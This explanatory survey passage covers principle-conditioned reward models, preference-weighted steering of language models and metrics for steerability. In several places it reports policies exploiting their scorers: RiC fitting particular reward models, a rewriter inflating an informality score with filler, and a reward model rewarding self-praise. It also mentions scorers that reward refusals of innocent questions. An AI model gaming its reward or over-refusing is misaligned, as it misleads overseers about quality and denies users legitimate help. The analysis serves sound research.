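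Tags still have a practical advantage for a company with many users. Gupta and colleagues point out that mixing parameters for every query takes a lot of computation when each user wants different weights, whereas a prompted policy uses the same parameters for everyone. A company that offers three or four fixed settings could avoid this repeated work by mixing the adapters once for each setting.

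## Can the reward model itself take its criteria from a prompt?

Every method so far starts from a fixed list of objectives. If a publisher wants answers that a ten-year-old can read, and no head scores reading level, someone has to rate thousands of answers and train a new head. A reward model that takes its criteria from a prompt removes this step. It reads a principle together with the user's request and the response:

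score = r(principle, request, response).

To score reading level, the publisher writes "prefer words that a ten-year-old knows" and runs the same model. The new criterion requires no new preference data, but the reward model must already have learned from some kind of data how to apply principles in general.

Users still won't see a difference unless a developer uses the new scores to choose among candidate answers, which takes effect immediately, or to retrain the policy.

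Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced a reward model that takes written principles in its prompt in *SALMON*. In Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, a language model compares responses according to a written principle, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. That reward model receives only the request and the response, so changing a principle means relabelling the data and training a new reward model.

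### Teaching a reward model to read principles

In SALMON, a language model labels the comparisons that teach the reward model to use principles.

1. A policy writes two responses, A and B, to each of about 9,800 prompts.
2. The same policy judges the pair by one principle at a time. Its preference score is log P(A) − log P(B), where P(A) is its probability of choosing A. Sun and colleagues average this over both orders of the responses, because language models often favour one position.
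3. A program attaches a random selection of principles to the pair and turns some of them into their opposites.
4. The principle with the most pronounced preference score decides which response counts as preferred.

The negative principles probably force the reward model to use the principle it is given. If every principle describes a virtue, the better response usually wins regardless of the principle, and the model can learn to ignore it. Under the negative version of the conciseness principle, a response should avoid addressing the task directly, which often reverses the label.

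The last step handles trade-offs in a way that a user may not expect. If a pair has a preference score of 2 for conciseness and −0.5 for ethics, the label favours response A because the responses differ more clearly in conciseness, even if ethics matters more.

Sun and colleagues first trained the reward model on 320,000 existing comparisons, half of them from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, so it didn't learn its preferences from principles alone.

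They released the policy they trained but not the reward model, and they didn't test systematically how it handled unfamiliar principles. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked on both problems in *RewardAnything*. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set 50 aside for testing. For each training example, several language models responded to a request. Four others (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then ranked the responses and scored each from 1 to 5 on how well it followed a principle. A program looked for the longest ranking in which at least three of these four models supported the order of every pair. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists.

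RewardAnything itself is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It reads a principle, a request and a whole list of responses, reasons in text, and then writes out scores and a ranking. Yu and colleagues trained it with GRPO, so here the reward model is the one that samples several outputs and gets a reward for each:

reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy.

The accuracy part compares the output with the judges' ranking and penalises large mistakes more than small ones. If the judges gave three responses 5, 2 and 1, swapping the top two brings a larger penalty than swapping the bottom two. Scoring the whole list together also saves time, because ranking ten responses takes one call instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair.

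Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), at NVIDIA, took their principles from people. Their method, described in *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), starts from HelpSteer3-Feedback, a dataset of about 40,800 prompts with two responses each. Up to three annotators wrote a paragraph about each response. DeepSeek-V3 turned these paragraphs into principles such as "code readability", along with a quotation from the paragraph and a verdict of yes, no or partially. Several filters followed:

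- A text-matching program removed principles whose quotation didn't plausibly come from the paragraph (2.2%).
- Wang, Zeng and colleagues dropped "helpfulness", since it describes overall quality (4.5%).
- They dropped verdicts of "partially", because nobody can say whether that means 25% or 75% (13.8%).
- They kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had raised a similar one, which they measured by comparing numerical representations of the wording.

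The last filter, by far the strictest, cut an initial 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Merging the three annotators' versions reduced these to 33,000, which contain 1,414 different principles. When three volunteers checked a sample, their majority verdict matched the extracted one 88.9% of the time. Requiring agreement removes differences in taste along with errors, as it does in HelpSteer2's filtering.

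Yes-or-no verdicts avoid a problem with rating scales, since two people may mean different things by a 3 for conciseness. They also give a simple score. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model to answer whether a response satisfies a principle, and defined the reward as

r = log P(Yes) − log P(No).

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, the reward is 0. At 0.9 it is 2.2, and at 0.99 it is 4.6. This scalar version generates one word and takes less than a tenth of a second. A generative version, built on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, reasons in text before answering and takes more than ten seconds.

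The reward model in *AdaPRA* (2026) also takes its criteria as input, but it evaluates long sequences of actions by AI agents rather than single responses. It can also revise the criteria it receives.

### How much of the score depends on the principle?

To test RewardAnything, Yu and colleagues built RABench from the 50 principles they had set aside. They took requests from RewardBench without its answers or labels, had ten language models respond while trying to follow a principle, and used the same four judges to rank the responses. Two people checked every ranking, and the final benchmark contains the 1,002 that both accepted, equivalent to about 31,800 pairs.

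| Model | Pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| FsfairX, an ordinary reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, RewardAnything's starting model | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything without principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| RewardAnything with supervised training instead of GRPO | 62.3% |

RewardAnything nearly matches GPT-4.1 on unfamiliar principles, which is impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model. However, GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges that set the reference answers, so its score partly measures agreement with itself. RewardAnything also benefits, because the same four judges labelled its training data. People checked the judges' rankings, but they only accepted or rejected them, which limits this problem without removing it.

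Without principles, RewardAnything keeps more than half of its advantage over guessing, which would score 50%. The principle accounts for the remaining 14.5 points. RewardAnything probably does this well without the principle because the ten models that wrote the responses vary in ability, and a stronger model tends to write a better response and follow the principle more closely.

SALMON's results show a similar pattern. Sun and colleagues tested their reward model on human comparisons from HH-RLHF, using principles that either suited the test or did not.

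| Principles in the reward model's prompt | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the model before it learned to use principles) | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| About helpfulness | 72.1% | 64.1% |
| About harmlessness | 59.2% | 71.2% |

The right principle improved performance by less than one point, while the wrong one reduced it by 6 to 13. The reward model clearly responded to the text, but it had already learned what people in this dataset preferred.

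Wang, Zeng and colleagues wanted a test with human labels, so they built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs of responses. It covers seven principles, including clarity, accuracy and avoiding repetition. For each pair, three annotators all agreed that one response satisfies the principle and the other doesn't. The researchers also used JudgeBench, which has hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, and RM-Bench, whose hard pairs each contain a correct but plain response and an incorrect one with more detail and formatting.

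| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLBFF, scalar | 83.6 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| RLBFF, generative | 86.2 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, no principles | 78.5 | 64.2 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| RewardAnything | 83.1 | 81.5 | 62.6 | 73.5 |

PrincipleBench is a weak test of following principles. A Bradley-Terry model, trained on similar data and given no principle, came within 2.1 points (about ten pairs) of the best score. All seven principles describe things that nearly everyone wants, so a model can do well by preferring good responses. A harder test would have models judge the same pair under two principles that favour different responses.

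The generative version did worse than every scalar model on PrincipleBench, though it did best on the other two benchmarks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason about maths and code give too much weight to correctness and too little to qualities such as repetition. RewardAnything was also at a disadvantage because it compares responses side by side and had to pick the right one in both orders to get credit. On JudgeBench it was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first, and 65.1% when that response came second.

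The hard pairs on RM-Bench are better evidence that principles help. Telling the reward model to judge accuracy should stop it from rewarding mere length, and the scalar version beat the Bradley-Terry model by 16 points on these pairs. However, someone had to choose the right principle for each part of each benchmark. The principle was "safety compliance" for safety prompts that a model should refuse, and "compliance with prompt instructions" for those it should answer. In ordinary use, the kind of prompt wouldn't be known in advance.

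When Wang, Zeng and colleagues used "accuracy of information" as the principle for every question, the scalar version scored 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench. It kept most of its lead over the Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench, but only 2 of 7.4 points on JudgeBench. They had previously used "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions. That is a strange principle for judging logic puzzles, and they seem to have picked it by searching for whichever principle scored best.

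RewardAnything's score of 83.1 on RM-Bench is corrected from the 86.4 that Yu and colleagues reported, which would have been the highest score at the time. The maintainers of the RM-Bench leaderboard noticed that 86.4 wasn't the average of its scores in the four domains, which were 76.7 for chat, 90.3 for maths, 75.2 for code and 90.2 for safety. RM-Bench gives each domain equal weight, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that the reported figure was an average over all samples, so maths, with 529 samples, counted for more than chat, with 129. The corrected score puts RewardAnything slightly behind RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter reward model that scored 83.9, instead of 2.5 points ahead of it.

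### From new scores to new answers

Sun and colleagues tried both ways of getting a principle's effect to the user. In the quicker one, their policy wrote 64 responses to each request, and the reward model picked the best under different principles. One request was for a hacking forum on the dark web. Under principles about helpfulness, the reward model picked a response warning that hacking is illegal and naming some legitimate places to learn about security. Under principles about harmlessness, it picked a plain refusal, and under principles about honesty, it picked an explanation that a language model can't access the dark web.

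Sun and colleagues say they hand-picked the questions, so the results illustrate the method but don't measure how well it works. The method also takes 64 times as much compute to produce each answer, and the reward model can select only from answers the policy already generates.

For the slower route, they trained LLaMA-2-70B with PPO three times, changing only the principles. The table shows its accuracy at choosing the best of several answers on a benchmark of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

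| Test | Before training | Helpfulness principles | Harmlessness principles | Honesty principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Harmlessness | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Honesty | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Each set of principles improved the quality it describes. But the benchmark has only about 60 questions per quality, so each gain amounts to one or two questions. Training lasted 20 to 50 steps, and the model already did well on two of the three tests, so there was little room for a larger effect.

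Yu and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with a single long principle requiring the policy to refuse harmful requests, answer safe ones, and make its refusals gentle and constructive. This principle was unlike any of their 200. Compared with a policy trained on a strong conventional reward model, the new policy refused slightly fewer safe requests and offered an alternative in more of its refusals. It also won comparisons of general quality, but the judge, GPT-4.1, had helped label RewardAnything's training data.

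Retraining makes sense for a company with one policy for all its users, but much less for a single person with unusual tastes. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used about 6,900 GPU hours to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with their generative reward model. The policy's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult chat prompts, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley-Terry model raised it only to 47.5. For each training prompt, the reward model applied whichever principle the annotators had raised, but the policy never received these principles, so it became a better general assistant without becoming steerable by users.

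### Three principles and two sets of weights

A user who cares about several things can give the reward model one principle at a time and combine the scores. Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps, and the policy writes a detailed answer. With invented probabilities and the RLBFF formula, the scores are:

| Principle | P(Yes) | Score | Contribution with 60% on accuracy | Contribution with 60% on brevity |
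| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.32 | 0.44 |
| Brevity | 0.20 | −1.39 | −0.28 | −0.83 |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | 1.12 | −0.31 |

The other two principles each have a weight of 20%. Suppose a brief answer has probabilities of 0.70, 0.95 and 0.40 on the same principles. Its total is 1.02 when accuracy has the most weight and 1.86 when brevity does, so the detailed answer scores slightly higher in the first case and the brief one scores much higher in the second. The reward model scores each answer once per principle, and changing the weights afterwards takes only arithmetic.

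Scoring each criterion separately also keeps the other criteria from influencing the verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the response is unchanged. This separation may also largely persist in a trained policy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which builds rewards from written criteria, finds that changing the reward for one dimension usually has little effect on unrelated behaviour, although increasing the reward for helpfulness made some of the most conservative policies more liberal.

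A weighted sum lets a high score on one quality offset failure on another, and this formula makes the problem worse because near-certainty about a quality can raise its score without limit. An answer even shorter than the brief one, and almost certainly wrong, might have probabilities of 0.05, 0.99 and 0.40. When brevity has 60% of the weight, its total is 2.09, higher than either of the other answers. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 on brevity would add another 2.3 points before weighting. Wang, Zeng and colleagues see the steepness near 0 and 1 as an advantage because it makes training concentrate on responses that clearly satisfy or clearly fail a principle, which is reasonable when only one principle is being scored.

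A single principle can instead state the priority in words, such as "Accuracy comes first. Among accurate answers, prefer the shorter one." If the reward model follows this principle, the wrong answer can't win, however short it is. But the principle doesn't set a cut-off for accuracy, so that is left to the reward model. If it counts a probability of 0.70 as accurate, the brief answer wins. Otherwise, the detailed one does.

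*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) combines written criteria with summed scores. Each dimension of its medical criteria ends with a failure clause, which names something that rules out credit on that dimension, such as delaying urgent care. The judge applies the clause while it reads, so extra material in that dimension can't make up for the failure. The scores for each dimension are then added, so high scores on other dimensions can still compensate.

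Yu and colleagues tested how the wording of priorities affects RewardAnything on RM-Bench's hard pairs. Accuracy was 82.5% when the principle was to consider only correctness, and 81.6% when it was to consider length only if correctness was equal. Accuracy was notably lower when correctness and length had equal importance. Listing aims without ranking them could be worse than giving almost no guidance, as the principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" did worse than "Good responses are preferred."

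The best wording gave a full set of rules, including one that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one. The hard pairs contrast exactly these two kinds of response, so the principle already stated which to prefer. The experiment shows that RewardAnything follows a clear priority, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would work for users who can't foresee which of their aims will conflict.

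### Showing the balance with examples

Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) steers a reward model with comparisons instead of instructions. The prompt contains up to 64 examples, each with a request, a preferred response and a rejected one. The model has to work out what the preferred responses have in common and use that to judge a new pair.

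Their method, ICRM (variational in-context reward modelling), has two heads. For each response, one gives a utility u and the other a confidence s. Two responses, A and B, then give

μ = σ(u_A − u_B) and τ = log(1 + e^(s_A)) + log(1 + e^(s_B)) + 1.

Here μ is the usual Bradley-Terry probability that A is the preferred response, and τ measures how much evidence the model has for it. Together they define a Beta distribution, which is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1:

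belief about the probability = Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ).

If μ is 0.8 and τ is 5, the belief is centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Raising τ to 50 leaves the centre unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to 0.06. An ordinary reward model gives only the centre.

When response A is the preferred one, training minimises

ψ(τ) − ψ(μτ) + (λ/N) × KL(belief ‖ uniform distribution),

where ψ is the digamma function, N is the number of examples in the prompt and λ is a constant. The first two terms push μ towards 1. The KL term pulls the belief back towards the uniform distribution, which treats all probabilities as equally likely, and it pulls harder when there are few examples. For a single pair, the loss is lowest at

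μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ).

With λ at 0.1, the stopping point is 0.92 for one example and 0.994 for sixteen. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss has no stopping point, so more certainty always lowers it.

This penalty is important for steering. Hong and colleagues reversed a fraction of the examples in the prompt and checked whether the same fraction of the model's decisions reversed. On a safety dataset with 32 examples, the average gap between the two fractions was 10 percentage points with the full method and 25 without the penalty. A Bradley-Terry model trained with examples in its prompt had a gap of 26 points.

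On RM-Bench, a 4-billion-parameter version of ICRM scored 60.5 with one example and 70.8 with 64. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data scored 70.2 with no examples. Someone who wants the usual preferences therefore gains almost nothing from ICRM, and has to supply dozens of examples to match the ordinary model. ICRM is useful for preferences that the ordinary model can't follow.

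Hong and colleagues used RM-Bench's safety prompts to study the balance between answering and refusing. Some of these prompts are harmless and should be answered, while others seek dangerous help and should be refused. They mixed examples that favoured answering with examples that favoured refusing, in five proportions. As the share favouring answering rose, the model became more accurate on harmless prompts and less accurate on dangerous ones. A developer can therefore adjust the balance gradually by changing the mix of examples, without stating a weight.

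The Qwen3 version, though, showed little trade-off between the two kinds of prompt. With 32 examples, its hypervolume was 0.99 out of a possible 1, so it could be nearly perfect on both. That isn't surprising, since a model that can tell harmless prompts from dangerous ones doesn't have to do worse on one kind to do better on the other. A real conflict would require a single prompt on which reasonable people disagree.

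The scores can also train a policy. ICRM, with eight examples of correct and incorrect solutions in its prompt, was used to reward a 1.7-billion-parameter model for solving maths problems. The trained model's accuracy on a set of 500 problems rose from 37.2% to 53.8%, compared with 51.4% when an ordinary reward model gave the rewards and 50.4% when a program that checks the final answer did. The examples came from other problems, so they showed the reward model what counts as correct without giving it the answers.

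### Criteria that oppose a reward model's habits

A reward model can easily follow a principle that matches its default preferences, but the evidence is more mixed for principles that conflict with them.

SALMON's reward model favored responses that praise themselves. Sun and colleagues added a sentence of self-praise to test responses and found that, with principles about helpfulness, the model picked the right response only 17.3% of the time, far below chance. After they gave it a principle that the AI "should avoid commenting its own response", accuracy rose to 89.8%. This fixed a fault that would otherwise have needed new training data, but the principle describes the self-praise almost exactly, so someone had to notice the problem first.

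ICRM can override much stronger tendencies. When the examples favoured the more harmful or dishonest response, it did the same on up to 89% of new pairs. Reversed comparisons are consistent, though, so the pattern is easy to detect.

Reversing a written criterion worked much less well in a test by Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had a language model reverse the criterion for 1,000 medical conversations and left the responses unchanged, so the judge's verdict should have flipped between pass and fail every time. It flipped in only 16.8% of cases for responses from Google's Gemma and 32.2% for responses from Llama. Some reversed criteria may not have been true opposites, in which case a response could fail both. The judge was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with no special training to follow principles, so a current reward model may do much better.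 It also changed its verdict in only 37.7% of cases when the researchers reversed the response instead, so its trouble was not limited to the criteria.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduced TradeoffBench and used it to test newer models. They gave judges the exact result of comparing two responses on each of five criteria, so the judges didn't have to work out those results themselves. The instructions said that a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on something, the judge had to say that the criteria didn't decide between them. The instructions also banned majority voting across the criteria.

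Six open models, running without step-by-step reasoning, made no mistakes when one response was better on every criterion or the two were equal. On 1,345 conflicts, they broke the rule between 9% and 81% of the time. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two responses to find choices that didn't depend on position. All 577 of these choices favoured the response that won on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned majority voting.

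Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem, and three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule twice in 9,720 judgements. They did much worse when judging actual text. On real responses where human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol still named a winner in 16 of 45 cases, and some open models did so in most cases. These models may still have been following the rule, because a judge that scores the individual criteria differently from the raters may not find any conflict.

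Even a reward model that follows its criteria exactly can't resolve a conflict between them if they don't say which takes priority. Pan and colleagues give an example with two answers about how to get to a university campus. One lists two options and mentions the cost, and the other briefly recommends a single option. One set of weights favours the first answer by 0.70 to 0.30, another favours the second by the same margin, and the written criteria allow both weightings. In a test with 400 conflicts of this kind, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 29.8% of cases without stating which priority it had assumed.

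## How is prompt steering measured, and how much does prompting an untrained model achieve?

A steerable policy changes its behaviour in the direction the prompt specifies, and by the right amount. The usual measures cover only parts of this, so a method can rank high on one and low on another. To compare these measures, suppose researchers test a policy with three preference vectors and record its average helpfulness and average harmlessness scores for each. It scores (3, 1) with all the weight on helpfulness, (2, 2) with even weights, and (1, 3) with all the weight on harmlessness.

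### Five measures

Hypervolume is the area of outcomes that these points dominate, measured from a reference point, here (0, 0). The point (3, 1) dominates a rectangle 3 wide and 1 high, with an area of 3. The point (2, 2) adds a strip with an area of 2 above that rectangle, and (1, 3) adds a square with an area of 1, so the hypervolume is 6.

A second policy does the opposite of what the prompt asks. It scores (1, 3) when all the weight is on helpfulness and (3, 1) when it is all on harmlessness. It produces the same points as the first policy, so the hypervolume is still 6. The calculation doesn't use the weights that produced each point, so it measures the range and quality of the outcomes but not whether users get the one they asked for. A third policy ignores its prompt and always scores (2.5, 2.5). Its hypervolume is 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, the highest of the three.

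The other four measures use the weights. As before, J(w) stands for the average scores under the stated weights w, so w · J(w) is their weighted sum.

- Rank correlation compares the order of the requested weights on an objective with the order of the scores. It is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are reversed.
- The inner product is the average of w · J(w) over all the tested vectors.
- The return at the worst-served preference is the lowest value of w · J(w).
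- The preference gap is the highest value of w · J(w) minus the lowest, so smaller is supposed to be better.

| Measure | Policy that follows the weights | Policy that reverses them | Policy that ignores them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypervolume | 6 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | −1 | Undefined |
| Inner product | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| Return at the worst-served preference | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
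| Preference gap | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The policy that ignores the user gets the best result on three of the five measures. The inner product narrowly ranks the obedient policy first. If the third policy always scored (2.7, 2.7), it would rank first on the inner product too.

Rank correlation comes closest to measuring only how well a policy follows the requested weights, but it doesn't depend on the size of the changes. A policy whose helpfulness score goes from 2.00 to 2.01 to 2.02 as the weight rises has a perfect correlation, although no reader would notice the difference. *Bone Soups* (2025) uses a related measure, the share of pairs of preference vectors for which the rewards are in the same order as the weights. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is twice this share minus one, so random behaviour scores about 50% on the *Bone Soups* measure and about 0 on Kendall's.

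Hypervolume also depends on the reference point. Lee and colleagues set theirs slightly below the lowest score that any method reached on each objective, so adding one very poor method to a comparison changes every method's hypervolume. Moving the reference point can also change the ranking. With the point at (−1, −1), the policy that follows its prompt scores 13 and the one that ignores it scores 12.25, which reverses their order. Hypervolumes from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and objectives.

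These disagreements occur in Lee and colleagues' summarisation test, where Panacea had the highest inner product (0.67) but the lowest hypervolume (0.79), while MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume (1.48) but came third on inner product (0.60). On harmlessness and helpfulness, Panacea served different preferences almost as evenly as MAESTRO, with a preference gap of 1.25 compared with 1.16, but its return at the worst-served preference was much lower, at 0.32 compared with 0.76. Lee and colleagues warn that the gap can also be small because a policy ignores the stated weights, so they read it together with the worst return and the front.

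### Who grades the answers?

All five measures are calculated from scores, and most studies take those scores from the same reward models used to train the policy. A policy that has learned to exploit a reward model's mistakes can score better on most of these measures without giving better answers.

Lee and colleagues tested for this by rescoring every method's existing answers with reward models that had played no part in training. MAESTRO still had the best front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. RiC had done reasonably well with the original scorers but did much worse with the new ones, and on both datasets its front fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues argue that RiC learns to reproduce particular scores from particular reward models, so it fits the scorers instead of the qualities they are meant to measure. This explanation is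 plausible but incomplete, because PPO maximises the same scores directly and should be at least as prone to exploiting them. The KL penalty may have limited that exploitation.

On HH-RLHF, the original harmlessness scorer rewarded refusals of innocent questions and the new one penalised them, so the same answer went from a positive score to a negative one. With the new scorers, the half of every method's front with more weight on harmlessness got worse on both objectives. BeaverTails is the cleaner test because most of its requests are harmful, so a refusal is often right.

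A second set of reward models can share the faults of the first, so some studies use a different kind of judge. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgments closely matched the reward models' scores. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that people would agree with those scores. *Bone Soups* also used GPT-4 and lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

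Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, avoid this problem by using answers that people have already rated. They turned 500 HelpSteer2 prompts, each with two responses, into a test in which a model must pick the response whose ratings are closest to the requested levels of qualities such as helpfulness. One prompt asks for a limerick about trigonometry. Raters gave one response 5 for helpfulness, coherence and correctness, and the other 1 for all three. If the requested levels of those qualities are low, the second response is the right choice.

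Their own method needs no preference training. An ordinary language model scores every response from 0 to 100, using the definition of an attribute and a few examples, and a program picks the response closest to the target. This steers the judge, as a principle does. The policy that wrote the responses is never given the target, so the test doesn't show whether a policy would write what a user asks for.

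### What a tag does without training

The best direct comparison between a trained and an untrained policy is Lee and colleagues' transfer test. They took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the text before the request, to state weights for humour and helpfulness and describe both. They also tried the reverse. They gave the same text to the supervised fine-tuned model, which had not yet undergone reinforcement learning and hardly responds to tags.

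The transferred policy covered most of a front, and its range was four to five times that of the untrained model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy had learned to follow preferences in general, not only for the objectives used in training.

The evidence for that general skill is weaker than the size of the difference suggests. Both pairs include helpfulness, so half of each new tag was familiar. The other two objectives both tend to reward short replies, since refusals are short and the humour scorer scores brief, casual replies higher than long explanations. A policy that had learned to trade detailed answers for short ones would do fairly well on either pair. Transfer to two unrelated objectives, such as formality and reading level, would be a harder test.

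### Contrasting prompts

In earlier work, *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024) tried to get more out of an untrained model by using several prompts at once. They gave each objective an expert prompt, which encourages that quality, and an adversarial prompt, which discourages it.

To write these prompts, they had the model generate a pool of responses to each question and scored each response with a reward model. Over several rounds, they showed the model the best responses as examples to get better ones, and the worst responses to get worse ones. They then gave GPT-4 the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and had it write one instruction that would lead to high scores and one that would lead to low scores.

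When the model answers a user, it calculates the probability of each possible next word under every prompt. The words then get the score

Σᵢ wᵢ × P(word | expert promptᵢ) / P(word | adversarial promptᵢ),

and a program rescales the scores so that they sum to one. Words that are too unlikely under the expert prompt are left out, because dividing by a tiny probability could otherwise promote nonsense.

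Suppose a user asks for animals to hunt, and the next word is either "deer" or "sorry". In this invented example, the ratio for helpfulness is 4 for "deer" and 0.5 for "sorry", and the ratios for harmlessness are reversed. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, "deer" scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 3.3 and "sorry" scores 1.2, so the model writes "deer" 73% of the time. With 80% on harmlessness, that falls to 27%. The weights are applied through arithmetic, so the method doesn't require the model to interpret percentages.

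The gains varied a lot between models. These are average rewards on HH-RLHF when Fu and colleagues applied the method to one objective at a time.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.47 | −0.17 |
| Llama-2-7B with contrasting prompts | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| Llama-2-7B after PPO | 2.68 | 2.77 |
| Phi-2 | 1.43 | −0.53 |
| Phi-2 with contrasting prompts | 1.76 | −0.20 |
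| Phi-2 after PPO | 1.85 | −0.41 |

On Llama-2-7B, the prompts achieved about a quarter of PPO's gain in helpfulness and almost none of its gain in harmlessness. On Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, they roughly matched PPO, but PPO had hardly improved that model. The method avoids training the policy, though it still needs a reward model for every objective. With two objectives, it also calculates four sets of probabilities for each word.

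### Miscalibration and side effects

Rewards show whether an answer got better, but not whether it changed by the amount the user wanted. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measured this with requests to rewrite a text, such as "make this slightly more formal". It used four attributes that a formula can score: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. It used no reward model, so there was no learned scorer to exploit.

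They treat each text as a point with one coordinate per attribute, scaled from 0 to 1. The steering error is the distance between the point the user requested and the point the model reached. It has two components:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance requested

side effects = movement at right angles to the request / distance moved.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.2 and a formality of 0.2. The user wants a difficulty of 0.6 and no change in formality, and the model produces a text that scores 0.5 on both. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. Miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, because the model fell a quarter short of the requested change in difficulty. The side effects are 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71, because the text moved as far in formality as in difficulty.

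All the models tested had large side effects. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had the lowest median, 0.72, which means its typical rewrite moved about as far in unrequested directions as in the requested one. Its median steering error was 0.45 and GPT-4.1's was 0.43, compared with 0.77 for picking levels at random. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were only slightly smaller.

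Some attributes seem to be linked in the models. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 for a text that was harder to read and more formal, or easier and less formal, the median error was 0.40. When they asked for one that was harder to read but less formal, or easier but more formal, it rose to 0.54. Separate controls would be most useful for this second kind of request.

Better prompt wording improved only calibration. Adding detailed instructions and removing the instruction to change nothing else cut the median miscalibration of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 0.67 to 0.44, but serious side effects remained. Sampling several attempts was more effective. The best of four attempts by this small model had a lower steering error than a single attempt by GPT-4.1 (0.40 against 0.43), so the model can write what the user wants but seldom does so on the first attempt. Picking the best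 attempt requires a reliable way to score each one, which exists for word count but not for honesty.

Chang and colleagues also trained the small model with reinforcement learning on two attributes, reading difficulty and formality. The mean steering error fell from 0.30 to 0.12, below the 0.21 that the untrained model reached with the best of 128 attempts. Side effects barely changed, going from 0.15 to 0.16. The starting figure is misleadingly low, though, because the untrained model copied 13% of the texts unchanged, and a copy has no side effects.

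Training almost eliminated the difference in side effects between matching and opposing requests, mostly because side effects on matching requests, which are easier, rose from 0.22 to 0.32. Those on opposing requests barely fell, from 0.33 to 0.32. The smaller difference is therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that training made the model better at separating the two attributes.

Models can exploit formulas too. In one rewrite, the trained model added filler to make a text less formal and changed "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted". The formality score dropped as requested, but the average sentence grew from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading level by almost three school grades.

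### Newer models

Models from the second half of 2025 still had trouble matching exact levels. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tested gpt-5-mini, grok-4.1-fast and gemini-3-flash by requesting passages of a given length at one of five reading levels. On average, the passages were within about a tenth of the requested length, but only 21% to 32% were at the requested reading level.

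All three models wrote passages that were about 2 to 3 school grades too easy for the two easiest levels and 9 to 12 grades too hard for the two hardest. Difficulty rose with the requested level, but much too steeply, so the models would score very well on rank correlation while missing most of the targets. All three are fast, cheap models, and their makers' strongest models may do better.

*GenCtrl* (2026) found a similar overshoot when models were asked to write stories with a formality between 0 and 1. Calibration stopped improving once models reached about 4 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still had an average error of about 0.25. If the requests were evenly spread, a model that always wrote at 0.5 would have the same average error. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), prompts contained settings such as "formality: 2/7", and a language-model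 judge rated how strongly the output showed each quality. These prompts changed the ratings less than a method that adjusts word probabilities directly, and even that method raised them by only 0.61 points on average for each extra point requested.

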